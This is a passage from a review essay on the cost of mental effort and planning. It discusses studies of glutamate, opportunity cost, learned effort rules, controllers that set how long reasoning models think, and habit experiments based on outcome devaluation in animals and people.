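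In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) propose that sustained mental control leads to a build-up of waste rather than a shortage of fuel. The waste is glutamate, which neurons use to signal and which can be toxic in excess. They suggest that a regulating mechanism then makes further activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in control, more costly.

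In one study, 40 volunteers spent about six and a half hours in the laboratory doing either hard or easy versions of repetitive tasks, including the N-back. A brain scan that measures chemical concentrations showed more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex of the hard-task group, but no difference in a visual region. The hard-task group also made more impulsive choices about money. Scientific American's *Why Thinking Hard Wears You Out* reports that both groups said they felt similarly exhausted, so the difference in glutamate was not matched by a difference in reported fatigue.

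The proposal also depends on the glutamate being outside the cells, where it would be harmful. *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance* (Möller, 2022) examines whether the measured concentrations fit what researchers know about how glutamate is distributed between the inside and outside of cells. Even if the proposal is right, a build-up over a working day does not explain well why people in one of the 2010 experiments avoided an effortful option within the first quarter of an hour.

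### Interference between tasks

Musslick and Cohen (2021) offer an intermediate view. They start by asking why the brain can't run several demanding tasks at once. In their account, which Otto and colleagues also describe, tasks share internal representations. Sharing helps a person learn new tasks quickly and apply old knowledge to them, but tasks that use the same representation at the same time interfere with each other. The brain avoids this interference by doing only one such task at a time, so its limited capacity is a side effect of a design that helps learning.

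This view gives a reason why opportunity costs exist, since doing one task now excludes the others. It also predicts that tasks should be costly if they overlap a lot with others or occupy a shared representation for a long time. Both predictions have some support. People prefer updating the contents of their memory frequently to holding the same contents for longer. When experimenters asked what wage people would want for slightly different versions of the N-back, resisting distractors was one of the parts that raised the wage most.

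The N-back doesn't distinguish between these theories, however. Otto and colleagues trained small neural networks on the 1-back and the 2-back and calculated three costs from each network's activity, based on the change in information, the interference between tasks, and the energy needed to move the network into the required state. All three were higher for the 2-back.

### Multiplying the rewards of a whole block

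Changing the stakes in two different ways should separate the theories better. The following prediction is a derivation from them. Suppose that planning a choice takes τ seconds and improves the expected reward by B points at ordinary stakes, and that a person usually earns R̄ points a second. Let m be the multiplier on the current trial, M the average multiplier in the block, and k a fixed intrinsic cost. If the reward rate simply rises with M, the person should plan when

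m B > M R̄ τ + k

When every trial in a block has the same multiplier, m equals M. Dividing both sides by m gives

B > R̄ τ + k/m

If the only cost of planning is an opportunity cost, the intrinsic cost k is zero and the reward multiplier cancels out, so making every reward five times larger should not change how much people plan. If there is also an intrinsic cost, its share of the total cost shrinks as the multiplier rises, so people should plan more.

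When the stakes of single trials vary between 1 and 5, both theories predict more planning on the rich trials. In the example below, B is 0.5 points, R̄ is 0.3 points a second and τ is 2 seconds, so the opportunity cost at ordinary stakes is 0.6 points. The intrinsic cost in the last column is also 0.6 points. Half the trials in the mixed block are rich, so M is 3.

| Trial | Benefit of planning | Opportunity cost only | Intrinsic cost only |
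|---|---|---|---|
| All trials ×1 | 0.5 | 0.6, don't plan | 0.6, don't plan |
| All trials ×5 | 2.5 | 3.0, don't plan | 0.6, plan |
| Mixed block, ×1 trial | 0.5 | 1.8, don't plan | 0.6, don't plan |
| Mixed block, ×5 trial | 2.5 | 1.8, plan | 0.6, plan |

The two kinds of cost also predict different behavior on ordinary trials. If B were 1 point, someone with only an opportunity cost would plan when all trials were ordinary, because the cost would be 0.6, but would stop planning on ordinary trials when they were mixed with rich ones, because the cost would rise to 1.8. Someone with only an intrinsic cost would plan on ordinary trials in both cases.

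The block test works only if time saved on one trial can be used to earn points on another, so the session has to last a fixed time. It also can't rule out every kind of opportunity cost. Daydreaming earns no points, so its value stays the same when the experimenter multiplies the rewards, and giving it up would look just like an intrinsic cost. If people planned more in the rich block, this would be evidence against the view that average reward alone determines the opportunity cost of time, but not against the broader theory of Kurzban and colleagues. If they didn't plan more, they might have got used to the larger numbers.

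The stakes experiments with the spaceship task mixed high-stakes and low-stakes trials, so both theories can explain their main result. In the largest replication, however, everyone completed 200 trials no matter how quickly they chose, so saving time gained them little within the task. People still planned less at low stakes, so they must have been avoiding an intrinsic cost or saving their attention for something outside the experiment.

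### Experiments on average reward

Otto and Daw (2019), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, tested whether people put in less effort when their time is worth more. None of their three experiments involved planning. In the first, 32 people had up to 600 milliseconds to judge which of two squares contained more dots. Before each trial they saw how much a correct answer would pay, an amount that drifted randomly between 1 and 100 cents. They completed as many trials as they could in 20 minutes, so a slow answer left less time to earn later rewards.

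People answered faster and less accurately when their average reward had recently been high. In the fitted equations, a rise of one standard deviation in average reward lowered the chance of a correct answer from about 65% to 61%, but sped up responses by only about 4 milliseconds out of 430. In the second experiment, 50 people had to press a button according to a circle's color and ignore which side of the screen it was on. Accuracy again fell when average reward was high, and on the difficult trials it fell by more than the faster responses could explain.

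In the third experiment, 33 people switched between judging a square's color and judging its pattern. Slower answers were no more accurate in this task, so people had no reason to trade accuracy for speed. They still became faster and less accurate when average reward was high. Otto and Daw suspect that people automatically withdraw effort when average reward is high, whether or not this helps. That would fit a fixed rule better than a new calculation of costs and benefits each time.

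These results show that average reward affects effort, but they don't show that opportunity cost is the only cost of effort. Otto and Daw point out that the same effect should occur whether or not effort also has an intrinsic cost. Their estimate of average reward changed slowly, with half its weight on about the previous four minutes, so it could rise and fall only a few times in a 20-minute session. They controlled for a steady trend over the session, but fatigue or boredom that came and went could still have influenced the result.

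A bigger problem for the theory is that the reward offered on a trial made no difference in any of the experiments. Someone weighing that reward against the average should try harder when it is unusually high. Taken literally, the results imply that raising every reward would make people try less, which neither side of the debate predicts. The higher average would reduce their effort, and the higher reward on each trial would not increase it.

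People may not have found it worthwhile to readjust their effort every few seconds. In *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025) gave people cues about reward and difficulty in a task with moving dots and in a Stroop task. The cues applied either to the next trial or to the next six, and people used them only when they applied to six. If changing one's level of effort is itself costly, experiments that vary the stakes from trial to trial may underestimate how much people care about the stakes. But this can't be true of every task, because people playing the spaceship game responded to stakes that changed at random on each trial.

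In the Stroop task of *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, people also responded faster when offered larger rewards, without becoming less accurate. The paper explains this with a model of reward per unit of time that includes a separate cost of effort.

Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025) challenge the opportunity-cost view most directly, in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*. They varied the value of an alternative task and measured people's ratings and performance on the main one. If effort feels unpleasant because of what a person is missing, a better alternative should make the main task feel harder and reduce performance. In the first experiment, changing how much the alternative paid affected neither people's ratings of effort and boredom nor their behavior. In two more, changing how enjoyable the alternative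 was may have affected the ratings, but speed and accuracy did not change with them. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people avoid hard tasks partly because they dislike making errors. That can't be the full explanation either, because some participants in the 2010 experiment preferred the easier deck despite making more errors on it.

Average reward seems to have a fairly weak influence on effort in these tasks. The preference for easy tasks at equal pay is larger and more consistent. Opportunity costs can explain that preference only if they include private alternatives such as daydreaming, which are difficult to measure.

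### A second task, and practice

The experiments that come closest to measuring the cost of planning have people do another task at the same time. In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), people made choices in the two-step task, sometimes while also doing a demanding concurrent task. They relied more on model-free learning when the concurrent task was present, and the balance between model-free and model-based learning shifted from trial to trial as that task's demands changed. Their response times also reflected how much computation each strategy required.

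This is good evidence that planning uses capacity that other tasks need, but weaker evidence that people weigh the cost. Participants may have decided that their attention was worth more elsewhere, or been unable to plan while doing another task. They also lost very little by not planning, since planning earns almost no extra reward in the original two-step task.

The cost of mental effort can fall with practice. Economides and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based reasoning in humans becomes automatic with training*, found that a second task no longer impaired planning in people who had already trained on the two-step task. On Musslick and Cohen's view, this could be because practice separates the representations that two tasks share. But Otto and colleagues note that people usually need extreme amounts of practice to do two things at once, and that it works mainly for tasks with different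 kinds of input and response.

In a cost-benefit theory, practice therefore has two opposing effects on whether an agent plans. It makes cached values more accurate, which reduces the benefit of planning, but it also makes planning easier. A commuter who has often driven to the depot may be able to plan the route while talking to a passenger. An experimenter who finds that long training produces cached behavior can't assume that planning stayed as hard as it was on the first day.

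### When people seek effort

People also do crosswords and play chess for pleasure, which a purely negative account of effort doesn't explain. In the first two experiments of Kool and colleagues, six of 67 participants seemed to prefer the harder option, choosing the easier one less than 37% of the time. In the third, 37 participants went through eight pairs of options that differed in appearance and position, and none preferred the harder option that strongly. Some of the six had probably just liked a particular color or side of the screen.

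Still, a minority of people choose harder memory tasks, number puzzles or anagrams for the same pay or less. Neuroscience News describes a 2026 review that argues people avoid wasted effort rather than effort in general. The review's evidence includes a finding that 10-month-old infants try harder at a difficult task after watching an adult persevere. However, *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* cites research suggesting that people stop avoiding effort only when the reward for it is adequate.

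In the equation above, enjoyment would lower k and could make it negative. A person might then plan even when planning brings no extra reward, as many people do in the original two-step task. But research on need for cognition gives this idea only limited support, because people who enjoy thinking did not respond less to stakes than other people did.

### The cost of thinking for an artificial agent

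Whether an artificial agent's cost of thinking is intrinsic or an opportunity cost depends on how people build and use the agent. Each simulation in the Go program Pachi had an opportunity cost. The recurrent network that Chen and colleagues trained had no other use for its capacity, so its penalty for each query worked like an intrinsic cost during training.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a variable amount of reasoning before it answers. The operator pays for each token (a short piece of text) and the user waits for the answer, but neither the expense nor the wait affects how long the model reasons unless something makes the model respond to them. Each token has an opportunity cost if the model has to divide a limited number of tokens among several problems or finish them all by a deadline.

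Developers can also subtract a fixed amount from the model's reward for each token during training. The penalty stops when training ends, but the model keeps whatever rule it learned under it. If the reward for a correct answer varied during training, the model could have learned to reason longer when more was at stake. If every correct answer received the same reward, it could not have learned this from the penalty, and telling it that an answer is worth five times as much may not make it reason longer.

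## Whether learned rules for when to think fail in unfamiliar settings

If people learn from experience when to think, they should sometimes think too much in unfamiliar settings. A dislike of effort can't explain this, because it would only lead them to think too little.

### Effort that no longer pays

In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) tried to get people to exert too much mental effort. Their 30 participants saw color words in mismatched ink, such as the word YELLOW in red. On every trial, participants could name the ink color or read the word, but only one earned points. Reading is easier, so naming the ink was worth the effort only when it earned points. Participants had to learn by trial and error how the colors and words signaled which task would earn points.

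During training, a single feature signaled whether naming the ink color or reading the word would be rewarded. That feature was the ink color for 160 trials and the word for the next 160. Suppose that red ink and the word YELLOW each signaled that naming would be rewarded. They never appeared together in training, but they sometimes did in the final 200 trials, and then reading was rewarded.

The Learned Value of Control model, which estimates the value of effort by adding up features, should fail when red ink and the word YELLOW appear together. Suppose the correct task earns 5 points and the extra effort of naming is equivalent to losing 1. Naming is then worth 4 points more than reading when naming earns the points, and 6 points less when reading does. A rule that starts at −6 and adds 10 for red ink and 10 for YELLOW is correct when neither feature is present (−6) and when only one is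 (4). When both are present, the rule gives −6 + 10 + 10 = 14, but the true value is −6.

Different weights wouldn't prevent this mistake. Let b be the starting value, r the amount added for red ink and y the amount added for YELLOW. To choose correctly in the other three cases, the rule needs b < 0, b + r > 0 and b + y > 0. Adding the last two gives 2b + r + y > 0, so b + r + y > −b, which is positive. Any additive rule that chooses correctly in those three cases must therefore recommend effort when both features are present. A rule can avoid this only by treating the pair as a separate feature.

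As predicted, participants wrongly named the ink more often when both features were present. Bustamante and colleagues found that the odds of this mistake were nearly twice as high as on control trials, where reading also paid but the colors and words had signaled neither task during training. Laziness can't explain the mistake, because reading was the easier task as well as the one that paid. Fatigue should also have led to more reading.

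People who saw more trials with only one of the two features also wrongly named the ink more often when both were present, and they earned fewer points per unit of time. These single-feature trials made up 0%, 20% or 50% of the final phase for three groups of ten people. Naming the ink was still worth the effort on them, so each one should have strengthened the learned value of red ink or the word YELLOW. Overall, naming the ink was worth the effort equally often in all three groups, on half of the trials.

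People improved over the 40 trials with both features, probably because they were gradually learning to recognize the pair. But they still made the mistake at the end, even though they saw after every choice whether it had been rewarded.

One result went against the model. People who saw more single-feature trials also named the ink more often on the control trials, which shared no colors or words with the single-feature trials. Bustamante and colleagues could reproduce this by letting the model learn the general value of effort faster than the value of each feature. They made this change after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. If the revised model is right, people can carry effort over to trials that share nothing with earlier ones except the task.

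It is less certain that people had learned the value of effort. They may have learned only that red means "name the ink", without weighing how hard naming is, and two such cues together would produce the same mistake. Bustamante and colleagues showed that their model fitted better than one that links colors and words directly to key presses, but a link from a color to a task would be harder to rule out. The reverse experiment, in which two features each signal reading and their combination makes naming worthwhile, would help. The training may also have encouraged people to attend to single features, and groups of ten are small.

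### Carrying a level of planning into a new setting

People may also carry over how much they plan from one setting to another. Held and colleagues tested this with 140 psychology students who played the spaceship task. For the first 125 trials, the pair of ships changed from one trial to the next 20% of the time for one group and 80% of the time for the other. The researchers' simulations had shown that planning earns more when the pair changes often. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. Nobody told the students how often the pair would change or that this affected how much planning would earn.

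In this shared test phase, the planning weight w averaged 0.79 in the group trained on frequent changes and 0.67 in the group trained on repeats. The group trained on repeats was also more inclined to repeat a choice of ship regardless of reward. The difference in w is moderate, at 0.4 standard deviations, and depends on the fitted model. When Held and colleagues directly checked whether people returned to a planet after a good or bad result, they found no reliable difference between the groups.

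The difference in w also has two possible explanations. People may have learned that planning was worth the effort, as Held and colleagues suggest, and carried over a rule for when to plan. Or frequent changes may have given them more practice at applying a result from one pair of ships to the other, in which case they carried over a skill that made planning easier.

Some carry-over was reasonable, because the test phase looked exactly like the training phase. Players could detect the new rate of change only by noticing how often the pair changed, which takes a while. Suppose a player from the repeats group sees 10 repeats and 10 changes. This sequence is (0.5/0.8)¹⁰ × (0.5/0.2)¹⁰, or about 87, times as likely if the pair changes 50% of the time as it is at the old rate of 20%. An attentive player could therefore have noticed within a few dozen trials. Held and colleagues estimated a single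 w for the whole test phase, so we can't tell whether the difference faded or lasted throughout. They mention earlier work from their laboratory suggesting that people learn such settings slowly and may find them hard to unlearn.

A learned rule for when to plan can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the rule gives the right answer in nine unfamiliar settings out of ten, and a wrong answer loses 5 points. Using the rule then loses 0.5 points on average. If working out afresh whether to plan takes effort equivalent to 1 point, the agent does better to use the rule. If the rule is right only seven times in ten, the average loss is 1.5 points, and the agent should work out the answer afresh.

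By this standard, the ink-naming mistake is the clearer failure, because people kept making it despite immediate feedback that it lost them points. The students who planned less had weaker reasons to change, since they received course credit but no bonus for doing well. Planning less may have suited them even if it earned fewer points.

### Learned controllers for language models

With a language model, researchers can freeze a learned rule for when to think and move it to a very different task. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to control how long a separate reasoning model thinks. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads the problem and the latest reasoning, then either lets the reasoning continue or prompts the model to give a more concise version, skip to the essential steps, or conclude. The controller learned from 7,500 mathematics problems, always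 paired with the same reasoning model.

Wen and colleagues then applied it, without further training, to science questions, programming problems and other reasoning models. The table shows some of the results, including the main case in which accuracy fell.

| Reasoning model | Test | Accuracy alone | With controller | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B (used in training) | Science | 32.8% | 42.4% | 58% |
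| DeepSeek 7B (used in training) | Programming | 38.4% | 42.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B (new) | Science | 58.6% | 63.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B (new) | Programming | 72.6% | 74.7% | 33% |
| Llama 8B (new) | Science | 26.3% | 37.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 32B (new) | Competition mathematics | 60.0% | 56.7% | 48% |

The one loss is small, a single problem on a 30-problem test. Although trained only on mathematics, the controller also varied how often it intervened. With the DeepSeek 7B model, it intervened at about 31% of its decisions on science questions and 21% on competition mathematics. This is good evidence that a learned rule can transfer. But all these tests consist of self-contained questions whose answers a program can check, so the new settings still had a lot in common with the old one.

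General-purpose language models did worse as controllers when they had no practice at the job, so knowing a lot about mathematics is evidently not enough to judge how much reasoning another model needs. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, cut the DeepSeek 7B model's reasoning on one set of competition problems by 76%, and accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.0%. Several of these models often shortened the reasoning on hard problems. MetaCtrl's own controller did the same before training. On the hardest problems in one test, it let the reasoning continue at only 0.6% of its decisions, compared with 77% after training.

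Wen and colleagues also tested ACTS, a controller that Xia and colleagues had published in June 2026. It raised the DeepSeek 7B model's accuracy on science questions from 32.8% to 40.9% but lowered it on competition mathematics from 50.0% to 36.7%. The drop may not be a failure of the learned rule, because ACTS needs a token budget, and Wen and colleagues set it at 5,000 for problems on which the model used over 10,000 without ACTS. They also used different decoding settings for the reasoning model from those Xia and colleagues had tested. A larger budget might have prevented much of the loss.

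### From mathematics problems to agent tasks

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, tested a learned stopping rule further from its training. Their system, BELT, predicts from a reasoning model's internal activity, among other things, whether an answer given now would be correct and whether the final answer would be. A simple rule then uses these predictions to decide when to stop. They trained BELT on mathematics and used it to control how long an agent thinks before each action in two text games. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld and simple science tasks in ScienceWorld.

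On new mathematics problems, BELT removed about half of the model's tokens without lowering accuracy. In ALFWorld, each of Ni and colleagues' learned controllers lowered the agent's success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points, from 33.6%, when it halved the tokens. In ScienceWorld, the controllers removed 85% of the tokens without lowering the agent's score.

The ScienceWorld result is weak evidence of transfer, because almost any stopping rule would have done well there. The 85% saving came from stopping at the first checkpoint of every turn, after a few short blocks of thought, which takes no judgment about when thinking helps. Of the 63 controller settings that Ni and colleagues tried, 60 scored at least as well as the agent did with unlimited thinking. Some thinking was still necessary, since the score fell from 21.4 to 8.9 when the agent did none.

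ALFWorld is a better test because thinking matters a great deal there. Without it, the agent succeeded in only 4.5% of games. A good controller should stop mainly when more thinking wouldn't change the action. When Ni and colleagues set the controllers to save about 65% of tokens, more than half of the stops changed the agent's next action. A changed action isn't always worse, but success rates did fall at this setting. The mathematics training may have taught the controllers to recognize a finished calculation, which helps little in deciding which cupboard to open.

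Another possible explanation is that ALFWorld has less unnecessary thinking to cut. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train a controller on ALFWorld itself and see whether it could save half the tokens without the loss. The measurements are also rough because they come from 134 games, each played once per setting.

The clearest failure is in OS-Pruner, an older method that Ni and colleagues rebuilt for comparison. It gives a probability of stopping at each checkpoint. After it was trained on mathematics, its median stopping probability in ALFWorld was 0.9987, and the probability was high from the first checkpoint onward. An agent that stopped with the probability OS-Pruner gave would almost always stop thinking at the first checkpoint.

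Ni and colleagues avoided this by resetting every controller's thresholds on a separate set of games. They chose thresholds that would save a given share of tokens, without considering whether the agent succeeded. With a threshold above 0.999, OS-Pruner performed about as well as BELT. It could still rank moments by their suitability for stopping about as well as BELT could, but its probabilities had become useless. A learned rule can therefore retain some useful information in a new setting and still lead to very bad decisions until someone recalibrates it.

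When Ni and colleagues moved BELT from mathematics to programming, it could save 30% of tokens on older problems and 44% on newer ones while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy, but they chose the threshold using the test results. A user facing a new kind of problem wouldn't have those results and might choose a threshold that saves fewer tokens or loses more accuracy. MetaCtrl needed no such adjustment, though the change it faced was smaller.

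### Thinking too little and pursuing the wrong goal

The goal stayed the same in all these experiments. Participants wanted points, the reasoning models had a question to answer, and the game-playing agents saw their task description again at every turn. The failures were in judging how much effort to put into a known goal. An agent that misses a change of goal makes a different error, which it can make even when it thinks for the right amount of time.

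A commuter who has to stop for a parcel on the way home can make two different errors. She may remember the parcel but follow a learned rule that the drive needs no planning, and stopping to think should correct that. She may instead plan carefully without ever recalling the parcel, and then thinking more might only lead her to a faster way home.

One error can also cause the other. If the commuter would have remembered the parcel after a few more seconds of thought, a rule that stops thinking too early also makes them miss the goal, and extra time alone should correct the mistake. If only a reminder works, a better rule for when to think would not have helped.

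A controller such as MetaCtrl adjusts only how much the model reasons. None of its four options makes the model check whether it is still solving the right problem. If the user's goal changed partway through and the controller still had the original question, it could help the model answer that outdated question sooner.

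## Whether cost-benefit theories explain insensitivity to outcome devaluation

An agent's estimate of the value of planning can be out of date. Suppose the commuter who chooses between route A, the usual road, and route B, which crosses the lifting bridge, has a parcel waiting tonight at a shop on route B. Getting home without the parcel is worth nothing, so route A is now worth 0, while route B is worth as much as before. But the commuter's cached value for route A is still 10.

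At the junction, the commuter uses that cached value to estimate the benefit of planning and gets 1.6, the same as on an ordinary evening. This is less than the cost of 2, so the commuter takes route A without planning. If the commuter had planned, they would have remembered the parcel and taken route B, which is worth 8 on average. The real benefit of planning was therefore 8, and the commuter missed a net gain of 6.

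If every payoff is five times larger, the estimated benefit rises to 8. This is still below the real benefit, now 40, but it is high enough that the commuter plans and discovers that route A is worth nothing. A commuter more confident in the old route would need a larger increase in payoffs. If the commuter gave the bridge only a 0.02 chance of being down, payoffs would have to rise more than 12.5 times before planning seemed worthwhile. So if a small rise in stakes fails to stop an old behavior, that is weak evidence against the theory.

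When planning would be well worth the time and effort, the theory can explain persistence only if the agent's estimate of planning's value is out of date too. A commuter who used tonight's values in that estimate would already know that route A was worth 0, and would take route B without further planning. So the theory has to explain why a commuter who knows about the parcel leaves it out of the estimate.

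Such an explanation is unnecessary when the animal loses very little by persisting. A mouse that presses a lever for ten minutes for a drink it no longer wants wastes only some effort, so it might be right not to plan even if it estimated the value of planning accurately.

### Longer training in animals

Adams reported in 1982 that long training made rats insensitive to devaluation by illness. Bogacz replots data from a later experiment comparing rats that had earned 120 rewards with rats that had earned 360. Again, the effect of devaluation at the start of the test depended on the amount of training.

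The mice that Manusky and colleagues trained in 2026 showed the same pattern. In the main comparison of 27 mice, those with two days on the 30-second schedule pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavor they had worked for, while those with seven days pressed about as much as on the control day.

In a second test, mice lost more by continuing to press. For an hour, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the wait. Mice with seven days of training kept pressing and earned fewer drinks than mice with two days of training, which pressed less. The seven-day group also pressed more in a short unrewarded test the next day.

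This second result is harder for a cost-benefit theory to explain. The mice had an hour of evidence that pressing lost them drinks, and because they were earning fewer drinks, they should have given up less by taking time to think. The theory could still account for the result if the estimated value of planning changes slowly, but the estimate would have to stay out of date for the whole hour and into the following day. The mice may also have had trouble noticing the new rule because they were used to unpredictable waits, although the mice with less training did adjust to it.

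Manusky and colleagues then used a drug to quiet neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier experiments had linked to habits. With this region quiet, mice with seven days of training pressed less for the devalued flavor and also adjusted to the second test. So the mice must have known enough to change their behavior, but something that depends on this region had kept them from using that knowledge. This could have been a cached value, a value-free habit or a fused sequence of actions.

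Factors other than practice also affect how quickly animals become insensitive to devaluation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever slid into the cage. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session and insensitive after six. A conspicuous signal should strengthen the response it triggers, and there is no obvious reason for it to make planning more effortful. But it might make the reward more predictable, so that the rats became confident in their cached values sooner.

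An animal's sensitivity to devaluation also depends on its experience with the devalued food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The change in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. In the final experiment, giving the rats more of this experience produced an effect even after overtraining. Some apparent habits may therefore occur because the animal has learned too little about the food's new value.

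### Longer training in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) produced the first evidence that practice has the same effect on people. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, M&Ms and corn chips, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. The 16 people with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but the 15 with three days kept pressing.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect. In the first two experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks or noises, and the experimenters then disconnected an electrode or removed an earpiece. In the third, people earned coins and then learned that some of the coins would now lose them points. The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, repeated the snack study outside the scanner.

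| Experiment | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

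Longer training did not reliably increase persistence in any of the experiments. People adjusted well in the shock experiment, where responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the electrode that was still live. In the noise experiment, one comparison gave weak evidence that 48 trials made people less sensitive to devaluation than 4, but the group with 96 trials showed no such effect.

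When de Wit and colleagues repeated the snack study, they told participants every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of the food. In the original study, participants heard this only on the first day, so the one-day group took the test the same day and the three-day group took it two days later. This matters for a cost-benefit theory because the original result may reflect fading memory of the instruction as well as practice, though de Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference in instructions is minor.

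Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack study in several laboratories and also found similar reductions in pressing after one and three days of training. Gera and colleagues got nearly the same result inside a scanner, so the stress of being scanned is less likely to explain the original finding.

Another test of habit changes how an action affects the chance of a reward, without changing the reward's value. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues had people press keys for coins. During training, pressing earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time, so people could earn more by not pressing.

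In the first of their three experiments, 50 people practiced one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. They pressed in about 90% of the available one-second intervals during training, but in the test this fell to 38% for the more practiced response and 36% for the other. The other two experiments also found no effect of extra practice. People differed widely in how well they noticed that the rule had changed, so some of those who kept pressing may have thought the old rule still applied.

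These experiments may have been too short to produce habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit (range 18 to 254). *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports a task in which longer training does produce habits. It argues that earlier experiments put too much practice into too little time and took place in settings unlike everyday life.

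A cost-benefit theory can account for the failures by assuming that planning in these tasks takes almost no effort. The participants had read the instructions, each key led to one snack or coin, and the plan had only one step. Planning would then be worthwhile even if its estimated benefit were low, however much people had practiced. But none of the experiments measured that effort, and the theory could have explained the opposite result by assuming that it was high.

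### Rewards that people still want

Group averages can hide large differences between people. In the study by Pool and colleagues, about a third of the participants clearly responded to devaluation, while the other two thirds pressed about as often for both snacks. They suggested that many participants had already formed a habit after a single day of training, which would explain why three days made no further difference. Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, take this as a sign that group comparisons may underestimate how common habits are.

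In a July 2026 paper, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They point out that someone who has eaten enough chocolate may still want to earn some for later. A participant might also keep pressing out of boredom, or to do well in the experiment.

To rule out such reasons, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned participants money, then announced that one of the two would now lose them money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly shifted their presses away from the devalued treasure, and most of the other 36 shifted somewhat. The 71 included 40 of the 52 students who trained for three days, but only 31 of the 55 who trained for one. Extra practice seems to have helped people understand the task, which is the opposite of what we would expect if habits had reached their ceiling after one day.

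People who rated the devalued treasure as less unpleasant also changed their pressing less (correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier snack data and found correlations of 0.20 for the study by Pool and colleagues and 0.28 for the one by Gera and colleagues. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence, although ratings are a noisy measure of what people want.

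Replacing the snacks with money also changed the stakes. A person loses nothing by pressing for an unwanted snack, but here people believed that each successful press for the devalued treasure would lose them money. A cost-benefit theory would predict more planning for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could make one treasure worthless and make another lose people money, then check that people understood both changes equally well.

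Watson and colleagues give other reasons why an animal might not respond to devaluation. It may be confused, may not yet have learned what its actions do, or may be trying things out because the rewards have stopped. The difference between devalued and valued responses is also often largest at the beginning of the test, and it shrinks as unrewarded responding fades. An experimenter who counts presses over a longer period is therefore more likely to find no difference and conclude that the behavior is a habit. Many animal experiments are also too small for finding no difference to be strong evidence that none exists.

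### Less time to respond

Some experiments have found stronger evidence of habits by limiting the time people have to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes one by Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days and another for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to respond very quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

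*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Extra practice biased them toward the more familiar set when they responded after about 0.5 to 1 second, but the bias had largely disappeared when they responded after 2.5 to 3 seconds. Poor understanding can't easily explain the bias, because the same people knew what to do when they had more time.

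These results show that practice strengthens an old response even when people usually override it. They are weaker evidence that people judged planning not worth the effort, because 300 milliseconds may be too short to plan at all. A more informative experiment would let people buy an extra second at a known price. A cost-benefit theory predicts that they would buy it when an error was costly enough.

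It is also unclear whether time pressure has the same effect after devaluation. In the experiments with swapped keys, the person has to find a new way to get the same outcome, whereas after devaluation the person usually has to stop responding. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests directly. In each experiment, participants practiced for 1,440 trials over six sessions and then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. The 29 people in the first experiment had to hold back responses that led to a devalued outcome, and the 28 in the second had to use new keys for two of the signals.

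The two tests gave different results, even though the training and time limits were the same. Whether someone presses an old key in a hurry therefore does not reliably predict whether they will keep working for an outcome they no longer want. Rafei and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people showed much stronger signs of habit when they had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them.

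### The planning weight and devaluation

If people keep working for a devalued outcome because they don't plan, those who plan more in the two-step task should respond more to devaluation. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this online in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. In the first experiment, 90 people played two interleaved versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would be worthless.

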